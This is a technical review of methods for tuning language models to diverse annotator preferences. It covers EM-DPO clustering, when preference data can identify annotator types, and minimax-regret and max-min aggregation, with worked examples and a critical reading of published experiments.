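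EM-DPO's margins exceed those of policies trained with the true country labels, perhaps because its five rounds of training moved its policies further. The margin depends on how far training has moved a policy as well as on how well the policy predicts. Doubling every implicit reward, for example, doubles the margin and leaves accuracy unchanged. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest instead that EM-DPO has found hidden structure within the countries, but the simulation included no such structure, since compatriots differ only by chance. Minimax regret uses the size of the implicit rewards without correcting for the effect of training, so if training moves one type's policy further than another's, that type will seem to have more at stake.

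The scoring also favours larger ensembles, because each country's result comes from whichever policy has the highest margin on that country's own test data. That policy is chosen from four for EM-DPO and two for the K-means baseline, while pooled DPO has only one. If four policies were equally good and their measured margins differed only by independent errors, the best of the four would on average score about one standard error too high. The score also does not measure whether EM-DPO sorted users correctly, since two countries can share a best policy. Comparing the E-step probabilities with each user's country, which the simulation records, would test the clustering directly.

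## Which preference data can reveal annotator types

EM searches for the mixture of types that makes the recorded choices most probable. If several mixtures make them equally probable, EM returns one of them, and the developer can't tell from the data whether it is the right one. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) defines the property that rules this out, *identifiability*, as the requirement that different parameters produce different distributions over samples. Swapping the names of type 1 and type 2 doesn't count as a difference. Without identifiability, even unlimited data may not determine the right mixture, so recruiting more annotators doesn't solve the problem.

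### Opposites that cancel

To study the question, Chidambaram and colleagues assume that reward is linear in known features of the prompt and response,

r(x, y) = b · ψ(x, y).

Here ψ(x, y) lists features such as length and formality, and the *preference vector* b holds the weight an annotator puts on each feature. Annotator types differ only in b.

Suppose half the annotators have the vector b, the other half have −b, and each makes a single choice between two responses. If d is the difference between the features of y₁ and y₂, a randomly drawn annotator picks y₁ with probability

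½ σ(b · d) + ½ σ(−b · d) = ½,

because σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t). This is true for every pair of responses and every b. The annotators may be split over length, split over formality, or indifferent to everything, and the developer sees the same coin tosses. One binary choice per person therefore can't identify the distribution of b.

The missing information can change the minimax-regret policy. Suppose 40% of annotators prefer A to B by 1 unit, 30% prefer A by z units, and 30% prefer B by z units. A wins 59.2% of comparisons whatever z is, but the policy should always give A if z is 0 and give A only half the time if z is 4.

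### What a third option adds

Now suppose each annotator chooses her favourite of three responses, A, B and C, which differ in a single feature that equals 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. Half the annotators give this feature the weight b, and half give it −b.

| Weights in the population | Every pairwise choice | A chosen from three | B chosen from three | C chosen from three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
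| 0 (all indifferent) | 50% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 and −1 | 50% | 37.8% | 24.5% | 37.8% |
| 2 and −2 | 50% | 44.1% | 11.7% | 44.1% |

Pairwise comparisons cannot distinguish the populations, but the share of three-way choices that go to B, the middle option, can. People who disagree strongly all avoid B, whichever end they prefer.

The difference comes from the shape of the logistic curve. Near zero,

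σ(t) = ½ + t/4 − t³/48 + …,

with only odd powers of t after the constant. Pairwise win rates therefore depend on the averages of b and b³ across the population but not on the average of b², which measures how far people are from indifference. If the three responses differ by a small amount ε instead of 1, B's share is approximately 1/3 − ε²E[b²]/9, so the missing average appears.

*The random coefficients logit model is identified* (Fox, Kim and colleagues, 2012) proves the general result for a model that economists use to study consumer choice. In Chidambaram and colleagues' restatement for preference tuning, one choice per person among three or more responses identifies the whole distribution of b, given infinitely many people and some further conditions.

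Very strong preferences must be rare enough that the averages of b, b², b³ and so on determine the distribution. The technical requirement is Carleman's condition. Normal distributions and all finite sets of types meet it, but some distributions with heavier tails don't.

The features must also vary in every direction around zero. If longer responses are always more formal, the developer can't separate a preference for length from a preference for formality. Fox and colleagues require only local variation, so the dataset doesn't have to include extreme responses. But the theorem assumes continuous variation, which a finite collection of texts can only approximate.

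Finally, b must be independent of the features, which means that the prompts and responses an annotator sees must not depend on her preferences.

The result also relies on the logit formula for choices among three options. Suppose some annotators pick B because a middle option feels safe. If this raised B's share from 11.7% to 24.5%, the developer would conclude that the weights were 1 and −1 when they were really 2 and −2.

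### When pairwise choices are enough

The example with cancelling preferences needs exact opposites in equal numbers. Let h(t) = σ(t) − ½. In a population with a finite number of types, y₁'s win rate is

½ + Σ_k η_k h(b_k · d).

Since h(−t) = −h(t), a person with vector −b exactly cancels a person with vector b in the win rates. If the comparisons cover enough different values of d, the win rates determine the share of people with each vector minus the share with its opposite. When no type is indifferent and no two types are exact opposites, these net shares account for the whole population, so anonymous pairs identify the types.

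In the two-response example, A's win rate of 52.9% can't reveal the types on its own. But suppose the dataset also contains pairs that differ in the same way to a smaller or larger degree.

| Difference relative to A and B | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate of the response on A's side | 44.6% | 45.8% | 52.9% | 58.9% |

If all annotators shared one preference vector, the win rate would stay on the same side of 50% throughout. The reversal shows that the annotators differ, even though nobody recorded who made each choice.

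Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, reach a similar conclusion without features. They prove that anonymous pairwise choices identify a mixture of two Bradley-Terry types over at least five items, except in special cases that occupy zero volume in parameter space. Counting equations makes five plausible. With n items, two types have 2n − 1 unknowns (n − 1 reward differences each, plus one share), and the n(n − 1)/2 win rates each give one equation. Four items give 6 equations for 7 unknowns, and five give 10 for 9. With choices among three items at a time, four items are enough.

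Shirali and colleagues' impossibility result for average reward rules out only methods that work for every population. They acknowledge that additional assumptions might make types identifiable. Examples of such assumptions are that there are exactly two types or that rewards are linear in known features.

Language-model preference data rarely consist of five items compared in every combination. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that the items are typically unique prompt-response pairs, and that meaningful comparisons require connections between items or their features. If each prompt has only two responses, the reward model must generalize across prompts, and identifying the annotator types depends on whether it does so correctly.

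Nearly opposite types are also hard to recover from pairwise comparisons, even though they are identifiable. Suppose 51% of annotators have a weight of 2 and 49% have a weight of −2. Another population, with 51.6% at 1 and 48.4% at −1, has the same win rate of 50.8% when the feature difference is 1. When the difference is 2, the win rates are 51.0% and 51.3%. The developer would need more than 100,000 comparisons with that difference to tell the two populations apart with reasonable confidence. About 50 three-way choices among A, B and C would be enough.

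Identifying more annotator types requires richer data. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices, first the best item, then the best of the rest. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) proves that two Plackett-Luce types can be identified from choices among up to four alternatives, or from rankings of each person's top three. For k types, rankings of the top 2k − 2 items or fewer cannot identify every mixture, so with four types, even a ranking of each annotator's top six would leave some mixtures ambiguous. Three options therefore don't guarantee identification when the developer has no features to connect the items.

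### Several choices from one person

A developer can also learn more by asking the same person more questions. Chidambaram and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which she recovers one annotator's vector from that annotator's choices alone. For a comparison with feature difference d and choice probability p,

b · d = log[ p / (1 − p) ].

Each comparison gives one linear equation, so a unique solution requires at least as many independent comparisons as there are features, or at least 4,096 comparisons for 4,096 features. The equations also use probabilities, which a single answer doesn't reveal, so the developer needs many more answers in practice. Chidambaram and colleagues conclude that the required number grows without limit as reward models become richer.

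Finding types is easier than finding every individual's vector, because people of the same type can supply different parts of the information. According to the paper's abstract, binary comparisons are still insufficient when each user provides finite data. But the proof covers only one choice per user, and its example no longer works if each user makes a second choice.

Suppose each annotator answers the same question twice, with independent noise. If everyone is indifferent, 50% give the same answer both times. If half have a gap of 1 and half have a gap of −1, 61% do, and with gaps of 2 and −2, 79% do. With two different comparisons, the developer can observe how one person's answers vary together, which depends on the average of h(b · d₁) h(b · d₂). Replacing b with −b changes the sign of both factors and leaves the product the same, so annotators with opposite preferences no longer cancel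 out. The product contains the even powers of b that were missing from single choices. If the feature differences vary as Fox and colleagues require and the other conditions hold, two linked binary choices per person can identify the distribution of b.

Without features to connect the questions, the developer needs more answers from each person. If she asks each person the same question m times, the fractions of people who choose A zero times, once, and so on up to m times give her m independent frequencies. With K types, she must estimate K win rates and K − 1 independent population shares, so she needs at least 2K − 1 answers per person, or seven for four types. The GlobalOpinionQA test had more than this, with 32 choices per user, but they covered different questions.

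Without assuming Bradley-Terry, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* what repeated answers add. They code a choice as +1 or −1 and measure persistent disagreement as the variance in average answers across annotators. Half this variance equals the rate at which two different annotators disagree minus the rate at which one annotator contradicts herself. With gaps of 2 and −2, those rates are 50% and 21%. Some annotators may also regard the responses as tied or incomparable, and repeating a forced choice doesn't reveal how many, so the developer has to let them abstain. Saravanan and colleagues tested their estimators only on synthetic data built to match the theory. Real annotators may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make them look more decided than they are.

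Response times can help reveal annotator types when every label comes from a different person, the case studied in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026). In the drift-diffusion model, average decision time depends on the strength of a preference but not its direction. A 50–50 split therefore suggests strong opposing preferences if answers are quick and indifference if they are slow.

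### The personality test

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the value of a third option on MPI, a set of 990 phrases that describe behaviour. Each phrase has a score of −1, 0 or +1 on one of five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In that order, the three simulated personalities have these preference vectors:

| | Share | Preference vector |
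|---|---|---|
| P1 | 30% | (3, 0, 2, 0, −2.5) |
| P2 | 30% | (−3, 0, −2, 0, 2.5) |
| P3 | 40% | (0, 2, 0, 2, 0) |

"Act wild and crazy" scores +1 on extraversion, so its reward is 2 for P1, −2 for P2 and 0 for P3. Each simulated user saw one of 50 versions of an instruction to choose the phrase that best fit their personality, then chose once from two or three phrases. P1 and P2 have exactly opposite rewards and are equally common, so pairwise choices contain no information about either.

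| Accuracy (%) | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with known types | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| K-means, then DPO, three options | 56.0 | 56.2 | 59.1 |
| K-means, then DPO, two options | 54.4 | 54.7 | 58.4 |
| Pooled DPO | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |

Among the policies trained without known types, EM-DPO with three options has the highest accuracy on P1 and P2 and the largest reward margins on P2 and P3. But pooled DPO is more accurate on P3, and K-means with three options has a larger margin on P1 (0.246 against 0.152). These results only partly support Chidambaram and colleagues' conclusion that EM-DPO with three options performs best on both measures.

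Pooled DPO's result on P3 matches the theory. P1 and P2 cancel, so the pairwise choices lean toward P3's preferences, and a single policy can learn them. Pooled DPO also has little room to do better on P3. If the phrases were evenly divided among the traits and between scores of +1 and −1, someone who knew every reward exactly could predict only 72% of P3's choices, because P3 is indifferent between many of the phrases. The limit for P1 and P2 would be 81%.

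A three-way choice also carries more information than a two-way choice, up to 1.58 bits instead of 1, and shows that the winner beat two rivals. With three options instead of two, K-means, which doesn't use the choice model, improved by 0.7 to 1.6 points, while EM-DPO gained 6.9 points on P1 and 3.4 on P2 but lost 1.7 on P3. More information alone should have helped on P3 too, so the pattern favours the identifiability explanation. The evidence is weak, however, because the standard error of a difference is about 4 points if each accuracy comes from 256 independent examples.

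A better test would give the two-option version data from many more users. If the personalities are exact opposites, the added users' choices shouldn't help it learn P1 or P2. A second test could use personalities that aren't opposites, for which the advantage of three options should shrink. Chidambaram and colleagues report neither test.

Even with three options, EM-DPO's accuracy on P1 and P2 was only about a third of the way from chance to the known-type accuracy. The known-type policies had more training data, which accounts for an unknown part of the remaining gap.

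### Prompts matched to expertise

Assigning prompts to annotators at random keeps differences between people separate from differences between topics. Companies often have good reason to assign prompts differently, for instance to send medical prompts to doctors.

Suppose half the annotators are doctors, who choose a short answer over a detailed one 80% of the time on any topic. The other half choose it 30% of the time. If annotators are assigned to topics at random, short answers win 55% of comparisons on every topic. If doctors make 90% of the medical comparisons and 10% of the rest, short answers win 75% of medical comparisons and 35% of the others. If the developer has only one choice per person and no record of occupation, they can't tell this population from one in which everybody wants short medical answers and detailed answers to other questions. A policy tuned to this pattern would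 give short medical answers to patients who want detail.

If prompts are assigned only by expertise, recording each annotator's expertise would solve much of the problem, because the developer could analyse doctors and other annotators separately. She could also give everyone a small set of randomly assigned prompts. But if doctors judge only medical prompts, the data will not include their preferences on other topics, and the developer can estimate their regret on those topics only by assuming their medical preferences carry over.

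### Preferences on a continuum

Anonymous pairwise choices are least informative when preferences vary continuously. A few discrete types are unlikely to have exactly opposite preferences, but a continuous population with people on both sides of an issue contains many people whose opposing choices cancel out in the totals. If b follows a normal distribution centred on zero, every comparison splits 50–50 whether the distribution is narrow or wide.

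Three-way choices remove this ambiguity, since Fox and colleagues' theorem covers continuous distributions, but accurate estimates may still need a lot of data. *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (2016) shows that the distribution's quantiles, and the share of people below any given value, are *irregularly identified* in this model. This means developers can't expect four times as much data to halve the error, as it usually does.

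This difficulty especially affects minimax regret because people at the edge of the distribution have the largest regret. Suppose people's reward gaps between A and B are spread evenly from −3 to 3, and the policy gives each response half the time. Dividing the population into two equal types gives average gaps of −1.5 and 1.5, and a largest regret of 0.75. Dividing it into four equal types raises the largest regret to 1.125, while the most extreme individuals have a regret of 1.5.

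## Computing one policy from the type-specific policies

Once EM-DPO has produced a policy for each annotator type, the developer has to build one policy for everybody. She needs to measure each type's regret under any candidate policy and search for the candidate whose largest regret across types is smallest. Chidambaram and colleagues do both without a reward model. Their derivation assumes that EM-DPO has learned the types correctly.

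### Regret from log-ratios

Type k's reward is the implicit reward of π_k plus a constant for each prompt, and such constants cancel in regret. Substituting the implicit reward into the definition of regret gives

R_k(π) = β E[ log π_k(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) with y drawn from π_k ] − β E[ log π_k(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) with y drawn from π ].

The developer samples responses to the same prompts from both policies, computes how probable each response is under π_k and under π_ref, and averages the log-ratios for each policy. She needs no new judgements from annotators. The first average doesn't depend on π, so she computes it only once.

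Rearranging the formula shows why regret can be negative:

R_k(π) = β [ KL(π_k ‖ π_ref) + KL(π ‖ π_k) − KL(π ‖ π_ref) ].

The last term lowers the regret of a policy that is far from the reference policy. In the two-response example, type 1 prefers A by 2 units. With β = 1 and an even reference policy, if the shared policy always gives A, type 1's regret is 0.33 + 0.13 − 0.69 = −0.24. The regret is negative because type 1's own policy gives up some reward to reduce the penalty.

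Chidambaram and colleagues count negative regret as zero and write the result [R_k(π)]⁺. A negative regret means that the shared policy incurs a larger penalty than type 1's own policy would, which the developer has no reason to aim for. Counting it as zero changes the largest regret only when no type has a positive regret. All policies that meet this condition tie, and the penalty can break the tie.

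### A game between a policy and a set of weights

The largest regret is awkward to minimise directly, because the type that has it can change whenever the policy changes. The developer can instead give each type a weight α_k, with the weights adding up to one, and use the fact that

max_k [R_k(π)]⁺ = max_α Σ_k α_k [R_k(π)]⁺.

The two sides are equal because a weighted average of the regrets is highest when all the weight is on the largest one. The problem is now a zero-sum game in which one player chooses the policy to minimise the weighted regret and the other chooses the weights to maximise it. Chidambaram and colleagues add the usual penalty, β KL(π ‖ π_ref), to what the policy player minimises.

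If the weights are fixed and all regrets are positive, the policy player faces ordinary preference tuning with the reward Σ_k α_k r_k. The best policy is

π_α(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( Σ_k α_k r_k(x, y)/β ) ∝ Π_k π_k(y|x)^{α_k}.

*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) includes a short derivation for any weighted sum of rewards. Here the weights sum to one, so the reference policy cancels from the final product.

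*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) uses this solution for max-min reward. Its objective is linear in the weights and concave in the policy, so the order in which the two players move doesn't matter. Substituting the formula for the best policy therefore leaves a convex problem over the weights alone, with one unknown per objective. The best weights equalise the objectives' expected rewards. In the regret game, the best weights equalise the regrets of all types with nonzero weight.

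One way to find the weights is the *multiplicative weights* method. After each round, the developer multiplies every type's weight by the exponential of its regret and rescales:

new α_k = α_k exp( η R_k ) / Σ_l α_l exp( η R_l ),

where η is a step size, not a type share. In the two-response example with equal starting weights, the best policy gives A 12% of the time, and the regrets are 1.52 and 0.70. With η = 0.5, type 1's weight is multiplied by exp(0.76) = 2.14 and type 2's by exp(0.35) = 1.42. After rescaling, type 1's weight is 2.14 / (2.14 + 1.42) = 0.60.

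| | Weight on type 1 | Probability of A | Regret of type 1 | Regret of type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 12% | 1.52 | 0.70 |
| After one update | 60% | 23% | 1.29 | 1.39 |
| After two updates | 59% | 22% | 1.33 | 1.29 |
| Solution | 59% | 22% | 1.32 | 1.32 |

Type 1 gets the larger weight because its preference is weaker, and without the extra weight its regret would exceed type 2's.

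*Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (2014) credits Freund and Schapire with showing that multiplicative weights solves zero-sum games when one can compute best responses. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) cites a worst-case bound of 2 ln(N)/ε² updates to come within ε of the smallest maximum regret, where N is the number of options available to the player maximizing regret. For four types, with regrets scaled to run from 0 to 1, the bound guarantees an error of at most 0.01 after about 28,000 updates, though the example above needed only two.

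Chidambaram and colleagues used 20 updates with η = 0.01, which would raise type 1's weight in the example to only about 53%. Their lightweight algorithm, as printed, also omits the previous weight from the update, probably by mistake. If a developer followed it literally, each update would start again from equal weights, and type 1's weight would never get much beyond 50.2%.

### Three versions of the aggregation step

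The full version plays the game directly. At every training step, the developer generates fresh responses from the current policy and scores them under that policy, the reference policy and all K type-specific policies. She then updates the policy by gradient descent and the weights on the types by multiplicative weights. This takes a lot of computing time, and with four types she has to run six models. The method provably converges if the policy can assign any probabilities to responses and each update comes close to the best response. Gradient descent on a neural network meets neither condition exactly, but the full version still optimizes the right objective.

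The lightweight version saves the cost of generating responses at every step. It trains on the recorded comparisons with a weighted DPO loss,

Σ_k α_k L_k(π),

where L_k is the DPO loss on type k's choices, and it raises the weights of types with large regrets. Chidambaram and colleagues report about an hour for the initial generation and scoring, then 15 minutes per round. Twenty rounds would take about six hours on eight H100 processors.

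With this substitution, the guarantee no longer holds. For given weights, the policy that minimises regret plus the penalty fits the weighted average of the types' *rewards*, whereas weighted DPO reproduces the weighted average of their *choice probabilities*. Weighted DPO is the same as the pooled fit, except that it weights the types by α_k instead of by their shares.

The problem can be hard to notice because the multiplicative weights may still equalise the regrets, but at a higher level than necessary. Suppose there are two equally common prompts. The first is the two-response example, and the second reverses the stakes, so that type 1 prefers A by 6 and type 2 prefers B by 2. Both types can do fairly well if each gets its way on the prompt it cares about more. By symmetry, the weights settle at one half in both versions. With β = 1 and an even reference policy, the full version gives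 the more strongly preferred response 88% of the time, and each type's average regret is 1.11. The lightweight version gives it only 56% of the time, and each type's regret is 1.76. More rounds wouldn't help, since the regrets are already equal. At β = 0.1, the regrets are 1.00 for the full version and 1.17 for the lightweight one.

The same example shows why the weights should be the same for all prompts. Son and colleagues choose new weights for each block of text as the model generates it, which protects the worst-off objective at every step. In the example, equalising regrets separately on each of the two prompts would leave both types with a regret of 1.32, because neither could accept more regret on one prompt in exchange for less on the other.

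The mixture version trains no new policy. Chidambaram and colleagues made it their main method in 2024 and moved it to an appendix in the later version. The shared policy is

π(y|x) = Σ_k w_k π_k(y|x),

and the developer chooses only the mixture weights w_k, which differ from the type weights α_k. Let R_kj be type k's regret under type j's policy. Regret is linear in the policy, so type k's regret under the mixture is Σ_j w_j R_kj. The developer estimates the K² regrets once, adds a row of zeros for an imaginary type that never has any regret (this does the work of the positive part), and solves a game with K columns and K + 1 rows.

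For two types, R_11 and R_22 are zero. If R_12 and R_21 are positive, the larger regret is smallest where

(1 − w₁) R_12 = w₁ R_21, which gives w₁ = R_12 / (R_12 + R_21).

A type's policy gets more weight when that type would lose more under the other type's policy. In the two-response example with β = 1, R_12 is 1.76 and R_21 is 5.27, so type 1's policy gets a weight of 0.25 and each type loses 1.32.

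For more types, Chidambaram and colleagues use *optimistic* multiplicative weights, in which both players update as if the latest change in regrets will continue into the next round. In *Optimization, Learning, and Games with Predictable Sequences* (2013), Rakhlin and Sridharan proved that such methods approach the solution of a finite zero-sum game at a rate of log(T)/T after T rounds. Chidambaram and colleagues obtain an error of order log(K) log(T)/T for the weights averaged over all rounds. With four types, the table has only 20 entries, and linear programming could solve it exactly in a moment. Most of the computation and memory goes to estimating the entries and storing all K policies.

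| Version | What the developer trains | Main cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | A new policy, on weighted regret | Fresh responses at every step, scored by all policies | Near the best policy, if updates are nearly exact |
| Lightweight | A new policy, on weighted DPO loss | One round of DPO training per weight update | None for minimax regret |
| Mixture | Only the mixture weights | Estimating K² regrets, storing K policies | Near the best mixture |

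### Compromise responses and random answers

The mixture's guarantee is only relative to other mixtures, and the best mixture can be much worse than the best policy. Suppose a third response, C, is a compromise.

| | A | C | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of type 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Reward of type 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 2 |

With a small β, type 1's policy almost always gives A and type 2's almost always gives B. The best mixture uses each policy half the time, which leaves both types with a regret of about 1. A policy that always gave C would leave each with a regret of 0.8. Mixing can't produce this policy, because a mixture never gives a response more often than the type-specific policy that gives it most. If C were worth 1.9 to both types, always giving it would cut their regrets to 0.1, while the best mixture would still leave them at about 1.

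More types make this worse. Suppose four types each value their own favourite at 2, the others' favourites at 0 and C at 1.2. An equal mixture then gives each type a regret of 1.5, while the regret under C is still 0.8. A mixture also can't use one type's policy on some prompts and another's on the rest. In the example with two prompts and β = 0.1, it leaves each type with a regret of 2, compared with 1.00 for the full version.

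To produce a response from the mixture, the developer picks type k with probability w_k and uses its policy for the whole response. The choice doesn't depend on the user's type, so users may receive an answer meant for another group. In the original two-response example, three-quarters of the answers that type 1 users receive come from type 2's policy. Somebody who asks the same question twice may get opposite answers. Other policies can also randomise, but they don't have to choose between the groups' separate answers.

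Multiplying the type-specific policies instead of averaging them can recover the compromise. The product Π_k π_k(y|x)^{α_k} favours responses that no type's policy considers too improbable. With equal weights, β = 0.1 and an even reference policy, it produces C 79% of the time, and each type's regret is 0.84. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar method, multiplying the models' probabilities for each next token. This approximates the product over whole responses and still requires several models in memory, although they can share most of their parameters.

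Shi and colleagues combined models tuned for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, giving each objective equal weight. Their method achieved 12.8% more reward overall than averaging the models' parameters, and they prove that parameter averaging isn't guaranteed to give the best policy. Their method did worse than retraining for the chosen weights when balancing harmlessness against humour. It also requires the weights as an input, so a developer who wanted minimax regret would have to find them first, for instance with the game described above.

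### How errors in the types reach the final policy

All three versions assume that the type-specific policies correctly represent what each type wants. If every estimated R_kj is within ε of its true value, the mixture found by solving the game has a true largest regret at most 2ε above that of the best mixture. But small errors in assigning annotators to types can cause large errors in the regrets. Suppose that in the two-response example the developer has learned type 1's policy correctly, but some of the comparisons used to train type 2's policy come from type 1 annotators. Ignoring the penalty, the results are as follows.

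| Type 1's share of the data for type 2's policy | Estimated gap of type 2 | Probability of A | True regret of type 1 | True regret of type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 25% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 5% | 3.0 | 40% | 1.20 | 2.39 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 57% | 0.87 | 3.40 |

Type 2 annotators almost never choose A, so a few misplaced choices of A are enough to halve the estimated gap. The developer would still see two equal regrets in every row, because she measures them with the faulty policy.

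A type that EM-DPO has hardly learned fares worst. If its policy equals the reference policy, every log-ratio is zero, so the type's estimated regret is zero under any shared policy and the game gives it no weight. The largest measured regret can therefore be small either because the shared policy serves all annotators well or because the developer has failed to learn what some of them want.

Even with correct assignments, estimating R_12 requires type 1's policy to score responses written by type 2's policy, which may be unlike anything in its training data. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO's implicit reward with explicit reward models on five datasets that differed from the training data. The implicit reward ranked responses less accurately, by 3% on average and 7% at most.

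Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, attribute the weakness to implicit rewards' reliance on particular words. Training that raises the implicit reward of one response may leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it. In tests with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, implicit rewards were less robust than explicit ones when the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses, but did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

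Type 1's policy might therefore assign too low a reward to a response because its wording is unfamiliar, which would overstate R_12. Both papers measure how often the reward ranks two responses correctly, but regret depends on the size of the gap between their rewards, so the papers' figures don't show how large the error in R_12 would be. A developer could check by training an explicit reward model for each type and comparing the regrets, but this would require the extra models that DPO was meant to avoid.

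## What experiments show about worst-group training

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis first tested minimax regret on a small problem with three possible responses, and later on a 7-billion-parameter language model. In both tests, the largest regret was lower than under pooled DPO, but how much the annotators would have gained is less clear.

### A test with three responses

For the 2024 version of their paper, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated 200 annotators, each of whom made 10 comparisons. They randomly assigned each annotator one of three types, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, which gave actual shares of 53.5%, 33.5% and 13%. Each type preferred a different one of three responses. A prompt consisted of three random numbers between 0 and 1, and a type's reward was ten times their sum, or 15 on average, for its preferred response and zero for the other two. The policies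 were tiny neural networks, and β was 1.

EM-DPO recovered the shares almost exactly. This was an easy case because, with gaps of about 15, annotators almost never choose against their type. Pooled DPO served the largest type and left the other two with the maximum regret. The minimax mixture gave all three types the same regret, with weights close to a third each.

Every response in this problem satisfies one type and gives the others nothing, so the three regrets add up to about 30 under any policy. These are the approximate values for the two policies.

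| Policy | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average weighted by share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives type 1's favourite | 0 | 15 | 15 | 7 |
| Gives each response a third of the time | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

No policy can have a largest regret below 10. But the reference policy in this test also gave each response a third of the time, so the minimax policy was nearly the same as the model before preference tuning. The test shows that the method avoids favoring the majority, but not whether it finds responses that several types like, because there weren't any.

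The pooled result is also more extreme than the DPO loss implies. With these shares, type 1's favourite should win about 60% of comparisons with type 2's favourite and 70% with type 3's. At β = 1, the policy that minimises the loss would give type 1's favourite only 48% of the time, and the largest regret would be about 12 instead of 15. At β = 0.1, it would give type 1's favourite about 98% of the time, which is close to what Chidambaram and colleagues describe. They report using β = 1 and a single random seed, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

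### The largest regret on a language model

The later version tuned Mistral 7B on simulated users from four countries (GlobalOpinionQA) and on three simulated personalities (MPI). It compared the lightweight aggregation method with pooled DPO and with uniform mixing, which gives each type-specific policy the same weight.

| Largest regret of any type | GlobalOpinionQA | MPI |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | 1.73 | 3.44 |
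| Pooled DPO | 3.18 | 4.14 |
| Uniform mixing | 3.54 | 6.26 |
| Reduction from pooled DPO | 46% | 17% |
| Reduction from uniform mixing | 51% | 45% |

Chidambaram and colleagues describe the improvement as "almost halving" the worst regret. That description is fair for GlobalOpinionQA, but on MPI it holds only in comparison with uniform mixing. They report no repeated runs or error bars, so readers can't tell whether the 17% reduction would recur if the training were repeated.

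A more serious problem is that regret is calculated from the implicit rewards of the policies that EM-DPO learned, and the same rewards guided the training of the shared policy. If EM-DPO misjudged what a type wants, the shared policy could score well while serving that type badly. This could well happen on MPI, where the learned policies predicted the choices of the two opposed personalities only 58% of the time. EM-DPO also used four types, although the simulation contained three personalities, so the worst-off learned type may not correspond to any of them.

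The size of the MPI regrets points to the same problem. Each phrase in that test has a true reward between −3 and 3 for every personality. A policy that answers with phrases from the list therefore can't have a true regret above 6, yet the reported regret for uniform mixing is 6.26. The policies may also produce text that isn't on the list, but the simulation assigns no true reward to it. The reported regrets are evidently not on the same scale as the rewards that generated the choices.

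Because the annotators are simulated, the researchers could check the result directly by having each policy choose among the listed phrases and scoring its choices with the true preference vectors. On GlobalOpinionQA, they could use the survey frequencies instead. The result would be much more convincing if the largest true regret also fell by 46%.

It is also unclear how much the search for the worst-off type contributed. The weights change little over the 20 updates. If one of four types had a regret 2 units higher than the others at every update, its weight would rise only from 25% to 33%. Much of the advantage over pooled DPO may therefore come from weighting the types almost equally instead of by their shares. Training with the weights fixed at 25% would separate the two effects.

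Neither pooled DPO nor uniform mixing aims at max-min reward, so these results don't help a developer choose between that target and minimax regret.

### What happens as the minority shrinks

The experiments on max-min reward vary the size of the minority more widely. Chakraborty and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter language model Tulu2-7B and had GPT-4 simulate annotators from written descriptions of their preferences. They first trained a single reward model on two groups in different ratios. The table's last column, calculated from their figures, gives the accuracy on a test set with the same ratio as the training data.

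| Ratio in training data | Accuracy on larger group | Accuracy on smaller group | Accuracy at the training ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

At 10:1, the pooled reward model predicts the smaller group's choices less accurately than chance. A developer who tested it on a representative sample of annotators would miss this, because overall accuracy is about the same as with equal groups.

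The next experiment compared a max-min policy with policies tuned on a single reward. GPT-4 judged the answers to 50 prompts according to each group's preferences, and a policy won when GPT-4 chose its answer over that of the original Tulu2-7B. The experiment covered three pairs of groups, with the following average win rates:

| Policy | First group (the majority in uneven data) | Second group |
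|---|---|---|
| Max-min reward | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |

Max-min reward gives the second group a win rate 11.8 points higher than the single reward does at a group ratio of 10:1. However, Chakraborty and colleagues appear to have trained the max-min policy with reward models learned from equal numbers of users in each group. A fairer comparison is with the single reward at 1:1, over which max-min gains 4.3 points for the second group and 1.4 for the first. Each average is based on about 150 judgements and has a standard error of about 4 points, so a difference of 4.3 could easily be due to chance.

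If the difference is real, the max-min rule may not be the cause. A single reward model that averages two groups' conflicting preferences gives weak guidance where the groups disagree. Using an accurate reward model for each group might help both groups under almost any rule for combining the rewards. Tuning a policy on the average of the two learned rewards would have tested this.

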